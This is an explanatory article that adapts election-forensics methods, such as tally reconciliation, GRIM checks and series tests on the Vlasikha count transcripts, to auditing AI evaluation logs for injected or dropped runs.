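# Detecting injected or dropped runs in AI evaluation logs with the methods of election forensics

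## Vote counts and evaluation logs: the terms and the comparison

Election forensics is the use of statistics to check published election results for signs that someone altered them. Analysts search the official figures, usually for single polling stations, for patterns that an honest vote would rarely produce, such as too many round percentages, or stations where nearly everybody voted and nearly all of them voted the same way. Hicken and Mebane (2017), in *A Guide to Election Forensics*, point out that the approach covers every polling station, including those that observers cannot reach, and that it quantifies the uncertainty of its findings. They also say that its main weakness is that the anomalies it finds are not proof of fraud.

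AI evaluation has a similar trust problem. An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, scores its attempts and combines the scores into one number, such as 62%. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and other people use them to decide whether to buy, fund or allow it. Often the laboratory that built the model also ran the attempts, kept the records and computed the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that this asks the public to take results on trust, and they want developers to release the underlying logs. If a laboratory does so, the methods that expose stuffed ballot boxes might also expose invented or missing attempts, depending on how closely a log resembles a vote count.

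### From ballot to published result

Voters at a polling station mark their ballots and drop them into a box. When voting closes, officials set the invalid ballots aside, count the rest and write down the station's totals: how many people were eligible to vote there, how many ballots were in the box, how many were invalid and how many went to each candidate. An election commission adds up the stations' totals and publishes the result. Hicken and Mebane's ideal data set has all of these figures for every station, and a national total alone is of little use to them.

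A count transcript records every ballot in the order in which officials read it out. Polling station totals lose both that order and the combination of marks on each ballot. Election statisticians have mostly worked from station totals, but *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) extended the work to transcripts of a 2024 municipal election in Vlasikha, near Moscow, which came largely from observers' video recordings. The study looked for ballot stuffing, the adding of ballots that no entitled voter cast. Falsifiers typically fill in these ballots themselves and add them as a pack, which stays together in the transcript if nobody shuffles the pile well.

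### From attempt to reported score

An evaluator first sets a protocol, which specifies the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring method. A run is one scored attempt by a model at one task. Kirgis and colleagues divide a run into inputs (the instructions and tools), execution (the steps the model takes) and outputs (the final answer and the grader's verdict on it). Evaluation software records all of this in an evaluation log, a file that lists each run with its task, outcome, time and settings. One widely available program is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Log Files* describes how Inspect logs runs.

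Sources use different terms. Inspect uses "task" for a whole set of problems, "sample" for a single problem and "epoch" for each pass through the set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, uses "testing run" for a whole batch of evaluations. The unit counted has to be a single attempt at a single problem. A further planned run on the same task is a repeat.

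The last step, computing a score from the log, is less mechanical than adding up votes. The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of runs that the grader marked as successes. But some evaluations count a task as solved if any one of several repeats succeeded, and others only if all of them did. How much a false record can change the score depends on the rule. With ten tasks and five repeats of each, turning one failure into a success raises the pass rate by two percentage points. If one success in five is enough to solve a task, the same change can raise the score by ten points.

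### Injected runs, dropped runs and honest changes

An injected run is a record in the log that does not come from the evaluation as described. Somebody may have made it up, or copied it from a different model or from a trial with different prompts. A dropped run took place but is missing from the log or from the reported score. Both terms leave the motive open because ordinary practice also produces plenty of records that look tampered with.

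Software crashes can distort run counts and pass rates without anyone intending it. When someone resumes an interrupted evaluation, Inspect reuses the completed runs, restarts the attempts that crashed, and writes a second log beside the first. An auditor who pools the two logs will count some runs twice. If attempts that were heading for failure crash more often than other attempts at the same task, restarting them raises the pass rate.

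Evaluators also drop runs to correct mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test of simulated airline customer service and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. After they openly excluded those tasks, the average score of 13 AI agents on a strict measure (success in all five repeats) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Inspect has a command for such cases, described in UK AISI's *inspect log*, that removes a run from the score, keeps the earlier verdict and records who removed the run and why. These records help only if the person who keeps the log is honest, because, in UK AISI's words, "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

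Choosing what to publish is the hardest case to classify. The International Network advises evaluators to try out prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another, to keep a record of the settings they discarded, and to tag each log as debugging, development or final. Leaving the debugging runs out of the score is then correct. But if a laboratory carries out the final evaluation three times and publishes the best as though it were the only one, the runs of the other two evaluations are dropped runs, even though every record in the published log is genuine. With 200 tasks, each of which the model has an even chance of solving, the best of three evaluations will on average score about three percentage points higher than a single one. This selection is tampering because of the description published with the score, which no test on the log examines.

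### The comparison

| Election | Evaluation | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Run | The smallest unit that enters the total |
| Polling station | Task group (tasks on one subject or from one source) | A subtotal to set beside other subtotals |
| Registered voters | Planned runs | The most units an honest total can contain |
| Turnout | Completed share | Units in the count, divided by that maximum |
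| Vote share | Pass rate | Units of the favoured kind, divided by units in the count |
| Observer | Outside evaluator | Someone who can keep a separate record |

The arithmetic of vote counts carries over to evaluation logs. Suppose a station has 1,000 registered voters, 500 of whom voted, half of them for candidate A. Stuffing the box with 100 ballots for A raises turnout from 50% to 60% and A's share from 50% to 58%. An evaluation usually completes all its planned runs, which leaves no room to add more, so removing failures is the easier fraud. If 500 of 1,000 planned runs succeed, dropping 100 failures raises the pass rate from 50% to 56% and lowers the completed share from 100% to 90%. Because the pass rate rises as the completed share falls, whereas ballot stuffing raises both turnout and vote share, an auditor would need to reverse the direction of a ballot-stuffing test to detect dropped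 failures.

A deeper difference is that an evaluation asks a single respondent many different questions. Peter Klimek, a complexity scientist who studies election data, describes an election in Scientific American's *What Does a Crooked Election Look Like?* as a "huge, standardized social experiment" in which separate groups of people all answer the same questions.

The tasks in an evaluation have fixed and very unequal difficulty, so a model may solve one every time and another never. The American standards institute NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, partly to estimate how hard each question was. Unequal difficulty can produce patterns that an auditor might mistake for tampering. If a log lists the repeats of each task together, ten successes in a row on an easy task are normal in an honest evaluation, although ten votes in a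 row for one candidate would look suspicious in a well-shuffled pile of ballots. Honest totals can also vary less than coin tosses would. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores exactly 50% each time.

Anyone with access to the model, the tasks and the settings can also repeat a run, whereas nobody may take a secret ballot back to the voter to ask whether it is genuine. The second result may differ from the first. The International Network notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, and that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Repeating the runs gives a second pass rate, with its own chance variation.

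The freedom to rerun a model also makes cheating easier. A ballot stuffer has to forge something, but an evaluator can repeat a task until the model succeeds, then delete the failures and keep an authentic record of the success. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

Finally, a voter roll exists before the vote, which limits the number of honest ballots and provides the denominator for turnout. An evaluation may never have had a list of planned runs. Without one, a log with 480 runs could be complete, or it could be what remains of a 500-run evaluation. The International Network considers it best practice to document and approve experiments before testing starts, but evaluators are not required to do so. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation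 "are only beginning to emerge".

### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is outside information that fixes what the log should contain. It comes in three kinds, and they settle different things.

A planned-run record specifies which runs the evaluator will make and how many, and it is fixed before the evaluation. It corresponds to the voter roll in an election. An auditor can use it to tell whether a run is missing or surplus, but not whether a run should have succeeded.

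Reference data are results that the auditor knows or assumes to be honest and uses to learn what normal data look like. Klimek's group used such data when they compared Turkish polling stations with the pattern of trustworthy elections. For an evaluation, the obvious choice is earlier results of the same model on the same tasks. Assuming that reference data are honest is risky if they come from the laboratory under audit, because they may contain the same tampering.

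An independent count is a second tally, or a repetition of the runs, by someone the reporting party does not control. Election observers use parallel vote tabulation, in which they record results at polling stations and compare their total with the official one. Outside testing is growing in AI too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government program that evaluates models on data they have not seen before. This gives an outside score, but only repeating the laboratory's own tasks under the same settings comes close to a recount of its log.

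### What a test result means

Suppose reference data put a model's pass rate on a task at 50%, and the log under audit shows 15 successes in 20 runs. If nobody tampered with the log, the runs did not influence one another, and conditions matched those of the reference data, the probability of 15 or more successes would be 2.1%. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least this unusual if nobody tampered and the test's assumptions hold.

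An auditor might decide beforehand to flag any log with a p-value of 5% or less. For 20 runs, this means flagging logs with 15 or more successes, since 14 or more would occur in 5.8% of honest logs. The test will then raise a false alarm on 2.1% of honest logs. Its power is the probability that it flags tampering of a given kind and size. If someone drops five failures and injects five successes in their place, the log will reach 15 successes if the honest runs produced at least ten, so the power is 59%.

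An auditor who runs more tests should expect more false alarms. In *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, Podlazov and Makarov (2024) tested the longest series of votes and the longest series of ballots without a vote for each of 11 candidates at each of nine polling stations, for a total of 11 × 9 × 2 = 198 tests. At a threshold of 1 in 198, honest counts would give about one false alarm on average. If the tests were independent, there would be none 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Podlazov and Makarov therefore treat a p-value below 1 in 198 as grounds for suspicion, which they write "is not yet proof", and as a reason to look closer.

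A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 198 tests to 5% or less, each test must use a threshold of 5% / 198, or 1 in 3,960. This stricter threshold reduces power. In the example with 20 runs, a log would need 18 successes before the test flagged it, and the power against five swapped runs would fall from 59% to 13%. An auditor who checks several hundred tasks one at a time will therefore miss much small-scale tampering. The correction also has to count every test the auditor tried, including those that flagged nothing.

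A p-value is not the probability that the log is honest, though reading it that way is the most common mistake. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reports the American Statistical Association's warning that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. Podlazov and Makarov make this mistake when they conclude from p-values below one in a billion that the chance of an honest station is equally small. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation at once, so a small one does not show which of them failed.

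Honesty is only one of those assumptions. Mebane told Scientific American that strategic behaviour and normal politics can produce many patterns that look irregular in elections. In an evaluation, a provider may change how it serves the model halfway through, or a grader may have a bug that affects one type of task. Either can produce a tiny p-value in a log that nobody tampered with, and an even smaller p-value would not rule them out.

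A high p-value does not show that a log is free of tampering. Even at the lenient 5% threshold, the test on 20 runs misses the five swapped runs 41% of the time. Each test also detects only some kinds of tampering. For example, shuffling the rows of a log after injecting a block of successes leaves the pass rate inflated but breaks up the long series that a test on the order of the runs would have caught.

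## Checking that the log is complete and adds up

Some of the most useful checks on a log involve no probabilities. An auditor counts the records, looks for gaps and checks whether the published score follows from the individual outcomes. A failed check means that something in the log or its description is wrong, though the cause is often innocent. Election officials do similar bookkeeping when they compare the number of ballots issued with the number counted.

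### What an Inspect log contains

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for Inspect's log format, lists well over a hundred fields, but an audit needs only about fifteen. Some of the names are confusing. The task_id identifies a whole evaluation, the run_id belongs to the log file, and the uuid identifies a single run.

| Field in Inspect | What it holds |
|---|---|
| task_id | Identifier of the evaluation |
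| sample_ids | The tasks in the data set |
| epochs | Number of repeats of each task |
| total_samples | Planned runs (tasks times repeats) |
| completed_samples | Runs that finished without an error |
| logged_samples | Runs present in the log, filled in only if someone stopped the evaluation early |
| scored_samples | Runs that received a score |
| id, epoch | The task and repeat number of one run |
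| uuid | Unique identifier of one run |
| started_at, completed_at | Start and end times, for each run and for the evaluation |
| model_usage | Tokens (word fragments) that the model processed, for each run and for the evaluation |
| error_retries | Errors after which Inspect restarted the run |
| limit | The limit that halted the run, such as a time limit |
| invalidation | Who withdrew the run, when and why |
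| history | Earlier verdicts on the run, with the author of each change and the reason |

The planned total cannot serve as a planned-run record, because it comes from the laboratory's own settings, which can change after the first results are in. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, users can add tasks, models or repeats to an existing set of evaluations by issuing the same command again with the additions. A laboratory could therefore look at the results of one repeat and then decide whether to run two more.

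### Filling in the grid

The auditor first makes a grid with a row for each task and a column for each repeat, then tries to match each record to a cell. Each cell should hold exactly one run. An empty cell is a hole, and an extra run in a cell is a duplicate. A record that fits no cell, such as an eleventh repeat in an evaluation with ten per task, is surplus.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 40 computer security challenges and ten runs of each, or 400 runs in total. Counting the records would not be enough to check this log, because a log with nine runs of one challenge and eleven of another also has 400. If the missing run was a failure and the extra one a success, the pass rate is too high.

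The rows should come from the published version of the benchmark, if there is one. Inspect lets users restrict an evaluation to a range of tasks or to hand-picked ones, so a log can contain every task selected in its settings and still omit the hardest quarter of the benchmark.

The auditor should also fill in the grid before cleaning the data. Dubois and colleagues recommend removing incomplete runs during preparation, which makes sense for studying how a model behaves but removes the evidence of what went wrong. Their example ends with a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 challenges. Because 1,247 is not a multiple of 60, the 60 combinations of model and challenge cannot all have the same number of runs. This could have an innocent explanation, since the incomplete runs had been removed and some models may not have attempted every challenge. An auditor who received only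 the cleaned database could not tell which explanation was right.

Retries complicate the grid, because the log of a resumed evaluation repeats the completed runs from the first log. UK AISI explains that the two logs share a task_id, so the auditor can group them. If two records have the same uuid, they are copies of one run, and the auditor keeps one. If two records in the same cell have different uuids, the model attempted the same repeat twice. The second attempt is a normal retry if the first crashed, but if the first finished and failed, the laboratory has to explain why that first attempt does not count.

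A forger who copies a successful run into an empty cell can give it a new uuid, so the auditor should also look for records that have the same start time, token counts and text. Short answers can be identical by chance, but two long attempts by an AI agent rarely are.

### Why honest logs have holes

Crashes are the simplest cause of missing runs. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* distinguishes errors that Inspect can catch from sudden termination of the whole process, for example when the computer runs out of memory. After a caught error, the log has the status "error" and keeps every run completed so far. After a sudden termination, the status stays at "started", and the log lacks any finished runs that had not yet been written to the file. Inspect keeps these runs in a separate database for three days, so an auditor who arrives a week later may be unable to recover them.

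The older files may be missing too. When Inspect runs a set of evaluations, by default it retries up to ten times and deletes the log files of failed attempts once a retry succeeds. A laboratory that expects an audit should turn this deletion off with a single option.

Evaluators can also affect the score by choosing to tolerate errors. Suppose a model solves 145 of 198 tasks, or 73.2%, and the evaluator has set Inspect to accept errors in up to 10% of runs. By default, Inspect does not score runs that end in an error. If 19 of the 53 failures end in a software error instead of a wrong answer, the score rises to 145 out of 179, or 81.0%, even though nobody has deleted any runs. The log may well have the status "success". Whether to count such runs as failures is a matter of judgement, because the model causes some errors and the network causes others. Inspect has an option to score them,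 and the auditor should compute the result with and without them.

Automatic restarts fill gaps in the log, but they can also raise the score. Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds half the time, gives a wrong answer a quarter of the time and crashes a quarter of the time. The pass rate is 50% if crashes count as failures, but 62.5% if each crashed attempt is restarted once. UK AISI warns about this effect and advises evaluators to check whether restarted runs have significantly different results from the others. Evaluators can use the error_retries field to make this comparison. It is best to compare repeats of the same task, since some tasks are both harder and more likely to crash.

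A run that hits a time or token limit is easier to deal with because its record shows which limit it hit. UK AISI's *Running Evals* describes two other features that can make the grid uneven: early stopping, which ends work based on earlier scores, and sharding, which splits an evaluation among several workers and merges their logs. With sharding, the auditor has to check that the merged file includes every worker's log.

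Invalidated runs need the closest scrutiny. An evaluator who discovers that a test environment was broken can mark the affected runs as invalid, and Inspect will repeat them the next time someone executes the set. A laboratory could use the same function to give a model a second attempt at tasks it failed. If a model solves 30% of its tasks and the evaluator invalidates every failure once, the pass rate rises to 51%. A real fault in the environment should normally affect some successes too, so an auditor should ask for the original verdicts on all invalidated runs. The function that marks a run as invalid takes an author and a reason, but the function that removes the mark takes neither.

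### Recomputing the score, the times and the tokens

Once the grid is in order, the auditor recomputes the score from the individual outcomes, using the rule the laboratory published. Inspect can do this, but for some scoring rules it runs code that the log refers to, and UK AISI advises users to allow that only for logs they trust, so an auditor is better off writing the few lines of code needed. The log also contains each model output and the reference answer, so where the answer is a number or a letter, the auditor can mark the output again.

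Times and tokens provide a second set of totals. Every run should fall between the evaluation's start and end times, unless it came from an earlier file. The log also records the maximum number of runs Inspect could carry out in parallel. If that maximum was ten but eleven runs overlap, somebody may have invented a time or changed the setting midway. The log should record any change to the setting.

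Suppose that 400 runs use an average of 50,000 tokens, or 20 million in all, and someone deletes 20 failures of average length. The remaining runs add up to 19 million. If the forger forgot to change the recorded total for the evaluation, it will be a million tokens higher than that sum. A mismatch can have an innocent cause here too, since abandoned attempts may have used tokens that aren't counted in any surviving record. The auditor should therefore compare the size of the gap with the number of restarts in the log.

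### What an edit history is worth

When someone changes a score using Inspect's functions for correcting logs, Inspect keeps the old value, adds the new one with a time, an author and a reason, and recomputes the overall result. UK AISI calls this a complete audit trail, which is accurate for a laboratory that wants to track its own corrections.

But users don't have to use these functions. UK AISI's own instructions include a simpler method, in which the user loads a log, changes it and writes the file back. A short script could use this method to turn failures into successes, or to delete failures and lower every total to match, without adding anything to the edit history. An empty history therefore doesn't show that the log is unedited.

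Checking the grid and the totals therefore catches honest mistakes and careless forgery. A careful forger can make everything agree, and a laboratory that discards an entire repeat and reports one fewer leaves no holes in the grid. Comparing the log with a copy that an outsider received when the evaluation ended would reveal later changes, but not earlier ones.

### Scores published without a log

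Evaluators often publish only a percentage and the number of questions, without the log. Arithmetic can still rule out some scores. On a benchmark with 198 questions, a model that gets 145 right scores 73.2%, and one that gets 146 right scores 73.7%, so a single run of each question cannot give 73.5%. That score is possible with two runs of each question (291 correct out of 396), or with one run of each and two questions left out (144 out of 196). A reported 73.5% therefore doesn't fit the description "198 questions, one run each", but we can't tell from the score alone whether the evaluator forgot to mention a second repeat or dropped two runs.

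Psychologists call this method GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) multiply the reported average by the sample size, round to the nearest whole number, divide by the sample size again and compare the result with the reported average. In the example, 0.735 × 198 = 145.53, which rounds to 146, and 146 / 198 gives 73.7%, not 73.5%. With percentages to one decimal place, the test can work for up to 1,000 observations, but its power falls as the number of runs grows. About 80% of all one-decimal percentages are impossible with 198 runs and about 60% with 396. With five repeats, or 990 runs, only 1% are impossible, and with six repeats the test is useless.

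Suppose the laboratory drops some failures from the log of the model with 145 correct answers out of 198, but still claims 198 runs. If it drops one, the score becomes 145 out of 197, or 73.6%, which is impossible with 198 runs. When the number of dropped failures ranges from 1 to 20, the test catches 17 of the 20 cases and misses only 4, 8 and 14. That is good for a test that needs only two published numbers. However, the test cannot detect a laboratory turning failures into successes while keeping the number of runs at 198, or publishing the best of several full evaluations, because each of these gives a whole number of correct answers out of 198.

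Evidence from psychology suggests that failures of the test are common and mostly have ordinary causes. Brown and Heathers searched 260 articles and found 71 that they could test, of which 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases and received nine data sets, all of which confirmed reporting errors. In several, the researchers had left participants out of the analysis but not out of the stated sample size, which is equivalent to dropping a run without reporting it. Other causes included a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells and a computer crash that had destroyed the final version of the data. In one case, Brown and Heathers had misread how the average was calculated.

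The same mistake is easy to make with AI scores. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the observations must be whole numbers and the sample size must be known. A benchmark that gives partial credit does not meet the first condition. One that averages the pass rates of several subjects also fails to meet it, unless the auditor adapts the calculation.

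*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) extends the idea to several scores at once. It deals with classifiers that sort items into two classes, such as scans with and without a disease. Given the number of positive and negative items in the test set, the scores depend only on how many of each the classifier got right. The simplest version of the consistency test tries every possible pair of these counts and checks whether any pair gives all the published scores, within rounding. If none does, either the scores or the description of how the classifier was tested must be wrong. A false alarm is impossible if the auditor has understood the scoring rule, so the test has no p-value.

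Several scores together are much harder to fake than one. A 2023 paper on the software *mlscorecheck* uses a test set with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, of which a classifier gets 81 and 850 right. Its accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity (the share of positives it finds) is 0.81, and its F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, is 0.4894. Suppose someone changes the sensitivity to 0.82 and leaves the other scores alone. The accuracy still requires 931 correct answers, so 82 positives and 849 negatives would have to be correct, and the F1 score would be 0.4925 instead of the reported 0.4894. Outsiders can make a similar check when an AI developer publishes a pass rate for each subject beside the overall rate.

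Fazekas and Kovács applied such tests to 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. Some researchers had scored only the round area that the camera shows, and others the whole rectangular image, whose dark corners make up about 30% of the pixels and are trivial to classify. In most papers, the researchers did not state which area they had used. About 30% of the scores fitted neither version. The rest fitted only one, so the test showed which of them had been inflated by including the corners.

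A second case comes closer to injected runs. A study that predicted premature births from 38 positive and 262 negative records reported an accuracy of 94.47%, averaged over five parts of the data. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of splitting the records and found none that could produce the study's scores, so the scores can't have come from the experiment as described. They did find a split that worked when they assumed that the researchers had added artificial records to raise the number of positives to 244. This is much weaker evidence, because the larger data set allows 2.6 million splits and one might fit by luck. The stronger reason to believe that explanation is that another group had already rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and blamed the artificial records.

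### How often honest tallies fail to add up

Tallies from Mexican polling stations must pass a check much like the grid. The ballots cast plus the unused ballots must equal the ballots received, and the number of people who voted must equal the number of ballots in the box. VoxDev's *The impact of human error in vote tallies* (2021) lists two further equalities, one for the sum of the votes and one for the sum of the voters. Challú, Seira and Simpser (2020), in *The Quality of Vote Tallies*, checked the tallies of five national elections, with about 125,000 polling stations in each, and found that more than 40% of the tallies failed at least one of the four equalities. The errors did not favour any party. They were more common where the poll workers had less schooling, and about 17% more common where the addition required carrying a digit.

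Because so many honest tallies fail the check, a failure is only weak evidence of fraud. If 1% of tallies were fraudulent and all of those failed, while 40% of the honest ones also failed, only about 2.5% of the failures would be fraudulent. Arithmetic errors should be rarer in an AI evaluation log, where software does the adding, than on a form that tired volunteers fill in by hand. They are more likely when somebody copies figures from several logs into a table.

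The size of a mismatch matters more than its existence. After the November 2016 election, Michigan officials audited 136 Detroit precincts where the number of ballots differed from the number of recorded voters by at least three. The Michigan Secretary of State's *Bureau of Elections releases Detroit precinct audit findings* attributes the mismatches almost entirely to human error. In about 39 precincts, according to WDET's *State Audit Finds No Voter Fraud in Detroit's November Election*, workers had left ballots in the tub under the counting machine. The auditors reconciled the counts in 65 precincts. In the others, fewer than 600 ballots were in question, out of about 250,000 cast in the city, and further work reduced that to fewer than 200. Mismatches were still common in a later November election, when 70% of the city's 134 absentee counting boards were out of balance, according to Detour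 Detroit.

An auditor of an evaluation log can make the same calculation. If three of 400 runs are missing without explanation, they can change the pass rate by less than one percentage point, whatever their outcomes were. Forty missing runs could change it by up to ten points, so it matters whether they are mainly on tasks that the model fails in its other repeats. That pattern could mean that someone removed failed runs, but it could also occur because long and difficult attempts crash more often.

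PolitiFact explains that under Michigan law, a precinct that is out of balance cannot be recounted, so its original result stands. The opposite rule makes more sense for evaluation logs, where the cells that do not balance should be rerun first.

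## Tests on the order of ballots: the Vlasikha count transcripts

Totals don't depend on the order of the ballots, so a forger who adds a pack of fake ballots and adjusts the totals will pass every bookkeeping check. The order of the count may still reveal the pack, because fake ballots form a block of nearly identical votes unless someone mixes them in well. Tests for such blocks need only one polling station's transcript, whereas tests on turnout and vote share compare many stations. Block tests also work on any ordered list of yes-or-no outcomes, including the runs in an evaluation log.

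In *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence*, Podlazov and Makarov tried such tests on the Vlasikha election, where they could also compare the statistics with physical evidence station by station.

### The election and the recordings

Vlasikha is a closed town that serves the headquarters of Russia's intercontinental missile force. In September 2024 it elected 15 council members, five from each of three districts. Each district had 11 candidates, and a voter could mark up to five candidates. Of the 17,189 registered voters, 35% took part, at one of nine polling stations or online.

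Voting lasted three days. After each of the first two days, officials sealed that day's ballots in a numbered bag and locked it in a safe overnight. After the third day, they opened the bags, stacked all the ballots together and read them aloud one at a time. Podlazov and Makarov allege that somebody replaced the contents of most bags at night. Each replacement would put dozens or hundreds of fake ballots into the stack at once.

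The transcripts cover between 256 and 577 valid ballots per station. The record of station 213 is the weakest. According to the companion paper by Podlazov and Makarov, it comes from a sound recording that missed the first 17 ballots.

Station 220 is typical of the suspicious ones. Most of its transcript looks random, with a clear lead for five candidates of the Communist Party, the local opposition. Three packs of nearly identical ballots, marked for the five pro-administration candidates who officially won the district, interrupt this sequence. In total, 129 ballots have exactly those five marks, and the bag from the first day also held 129 ballots.

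### The longest series

To test one candidate, the analyst codes each ballot as 1 if it has a mark for that candidate and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of ballots, p the share with a mark, q = 1 − p the share without, and s the length of the longest series of marks.

The probability that a series of at least s marks begins with the very first ballot is p^s. A series that begins later needs an unmarked ballot just before it, so its probability is q × p^s, and there are n − s later positions where it could begin. Adding these up gives

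p-value ≤ [1 + q(n − s)] × p^s

The sum counts a transcript with two such series twice, so the result can be too high but never too low. For example, with ten ballots and an even split, the sum gives 56% for a series of three or more, while the true figure is 51%.

At station 220, one of the winning candidates had marks on 170 of 346 ballots, and 77 of those marks came in a row. Here p is 0.491, so p^77 is about 10^-23.8. The bracketed factor is about 138, which makes the p-value at most 10^-21.6.

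The formula also works for runs of ballots without a mark. At station 219, a popular Communist candidate received 114 votes on 355 ballots but none on a stretch of 130 (p = 10^-20). Nobody had mixed the ballots there, so Podlazov and Makarov could trace ballots 96 to 221, all within that stretch, to the first day's bag.

They also calculate the exact p-value by adding one ballot at a time. A program stores the probability of each combination of the longest series so far and the length of the current series. A marked ballot, which has probability p, lengthens the current series and may set a new record. An unmarked ballot, which has probability q, resets the current series to zero. After n ballots, the p-value is the total probability that the record is at least s. For the Vlasikha data, the simple formula is at most 5% too high whenever the p-value is below 10%.

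The test's weakness is that its result depends on one series. If a transcriber misread a single ballot in the middle of the 77, the series would split in two and the p-value would rise from 10^-21.6 to about 10^-9.6. Partial mixing of the pile would split the series in more places and raise the p-value further.

### Too few series

Mixing that isn't thorough leaves fragments of the pack intact, so the transcript switches between marks and absences less often than it should. The series-count test uses this. The first ballot always begins a series. Each of the other n − 1 ballots begins a new one if it differs from the ballot before it, which has probability pq + qp = 2pq. The expected number of series is therefore

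1 + (n − 1) × 2pq

For the same candidate at station 220, the expected number of series is 173. With θ = 2pq, the variance is (2n − 3)θ − (3n − 5)θ², which gives a standard deviation of about 9. The transcript has 68 series, more than 11 standard deviations below the expected number. The exact p-value is 10^-31.2. A normal approximation gives a value near 10^-29, but such approximations are poor this far from the mean. The exact calculation again goes ballot by ballot, this time storing the number of series so far and whether the last ballot had a mark.

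The counts in the two papers differ by one. In the companion paper, Podlazov and Makarov count the switches between series, and there is always one fewer switch than series (67 instead of 68 in this example). The p-values are the same.

A single misread ballot adds at most two series, so transcription errors have little effect on the series-count test. The test loses power when nearly all the ballots are alike. At station 218, where 382 of the 577 ballots form an identical stretch, one opposition candidate has only 22 votes. With so few votes, chance would produce about 43 series, so the 35 in the transcript are not unusual.

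### What the calculations assume

Both tests assume that in an honest count each ballot is independent of the one before it and that a candidate's support is constant throughout the pile. Podlazov and Makarov acknowledge that families and friends vote together but argue that their ballots scatter when they fall into the box and again when officials take them out.

The tests also take p from the transcript itself, fake ballots included. This makes them cautious about the favoured candidates, since stuffing raises those candidates' apparent support and makes long series of marks for them look more likely. But it can also lead the tests to flag a series made up entirely of real ballots. At station 214, an opposition candidate had 55 marks on 388 ballots, and nine of them came in a row, for a p-value of 10^-5.1. The companion paper estimates that about 260 of those ballots were fake. Among the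 remaining 128, the candidate's support was 43%, and a series of nine would have a p-value of about 3%. An auditor therefore can't clean up a count by deleting the flagged ballots.

The segment test checks whether support is constant. It divides the transcript into 12 equal segments and compares the number of marks in each, k, with the average, μ. The variance σ² of k is npq / 12. If support is constant, the sum of (k − μ)² / σ² over the segments follows a chi-squared distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. The sum then has a mean of 11 and exceeds 19.7 in 5% of honest counts. At station 220, each segment has about 29 ballots and on average 14 marks for the candidate in the example. A segment entirely inside the pack has 29 marks, which alone add about 30 to the sum.

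A high sum is weaker evidence of fraud than a long series, because support can change for honest reasons. For example, Podlazov and Makarov note that opposition voters may wait until the third day to vote because they fear for ballots stored overnight. The test is also only approximate for segments of this size, and it understates very small p-values. It is most useful at station 215, the only station without signs of swapped ballots, where it finds no meaningful change in support.

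### Tests that use the whole ballot

Real voters mark each of the winning candidates fairly often, so a run of four or five fake ballots doesn't stand out in the sequence for a single candidate. But hardly any real voters mark all five winners. At station 215, only six of 473 ballots had marks for all five of the district's official winners. In the same district, 176 of 318 ballots at station 216 and 175 of 290 at station 217 did. The bags at those two stations had held 181 and 177 ballots, respectively.

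The whole-ballot test uses this. It codes a ballot as 1 if it has marks for all five of the station's leading candidates and as 0 otherwise, then applies the same formulas. Real ballots become long series of zeros and the fragments of a pack become short series of ones, so even small fragments reduce the number of switches.

In the companion paper, Podlazov and Makarov add two measures that have no p-value. To show where a pack lies, they calculate the average distance between all pairs of ballots in a moving window of 25. The distance between two ballots is the number of candidates on whom they differ, so two ballots with five marks each and three names in common are at distance 4. The average is nearly flat at station 215, falls to zero inside the packs at station 214, and stays at or near zero at station 218.

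The other measure is entropy, which describes how varied the ballots are. With 11 candidates and one to five marks per ballot, there are 1,023 ways to fill in a valid ballot. If a share f of the ballots is filled in a particular way, the entropy is the sum of −f log₂ f over all the ways that occur. It is 1 bit if the voters split evenly between two fixed lists, and about 10 bits if they mark at random. Shuffling the pile does not change the entropy, so it is useful even when falsifiers mix the ballots thoroughly.

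Nobody knows in advance what the entropy of an honest station should be, since it depends on the number of seats and how close the contest is. Station 215 had the highest value. The companion paper calls fraud moderate when entropy is between 3 and 5 bits (stations 213, 219 and 220), strong between 1 and 3 (214, 216 and 217) and monstrous below 1 (218). These limits come from the same nine Vlasikha stations, so applying them elsewhere would require reference data.

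### Correcting for many candidates

With 11 candidates and two kinds of series, the longest-series test gives 22 p-values per station. To allow for this, Podlazov and Makarov take the smallest value, α, and replace it with 1 − (1 − α)^22, which is about 22α when α is tiny. At station 220, this raises the p-value from 10^-21.6 to 10^-20.3. The series-count test gives one p-value per candidate, so its exponent is 11.

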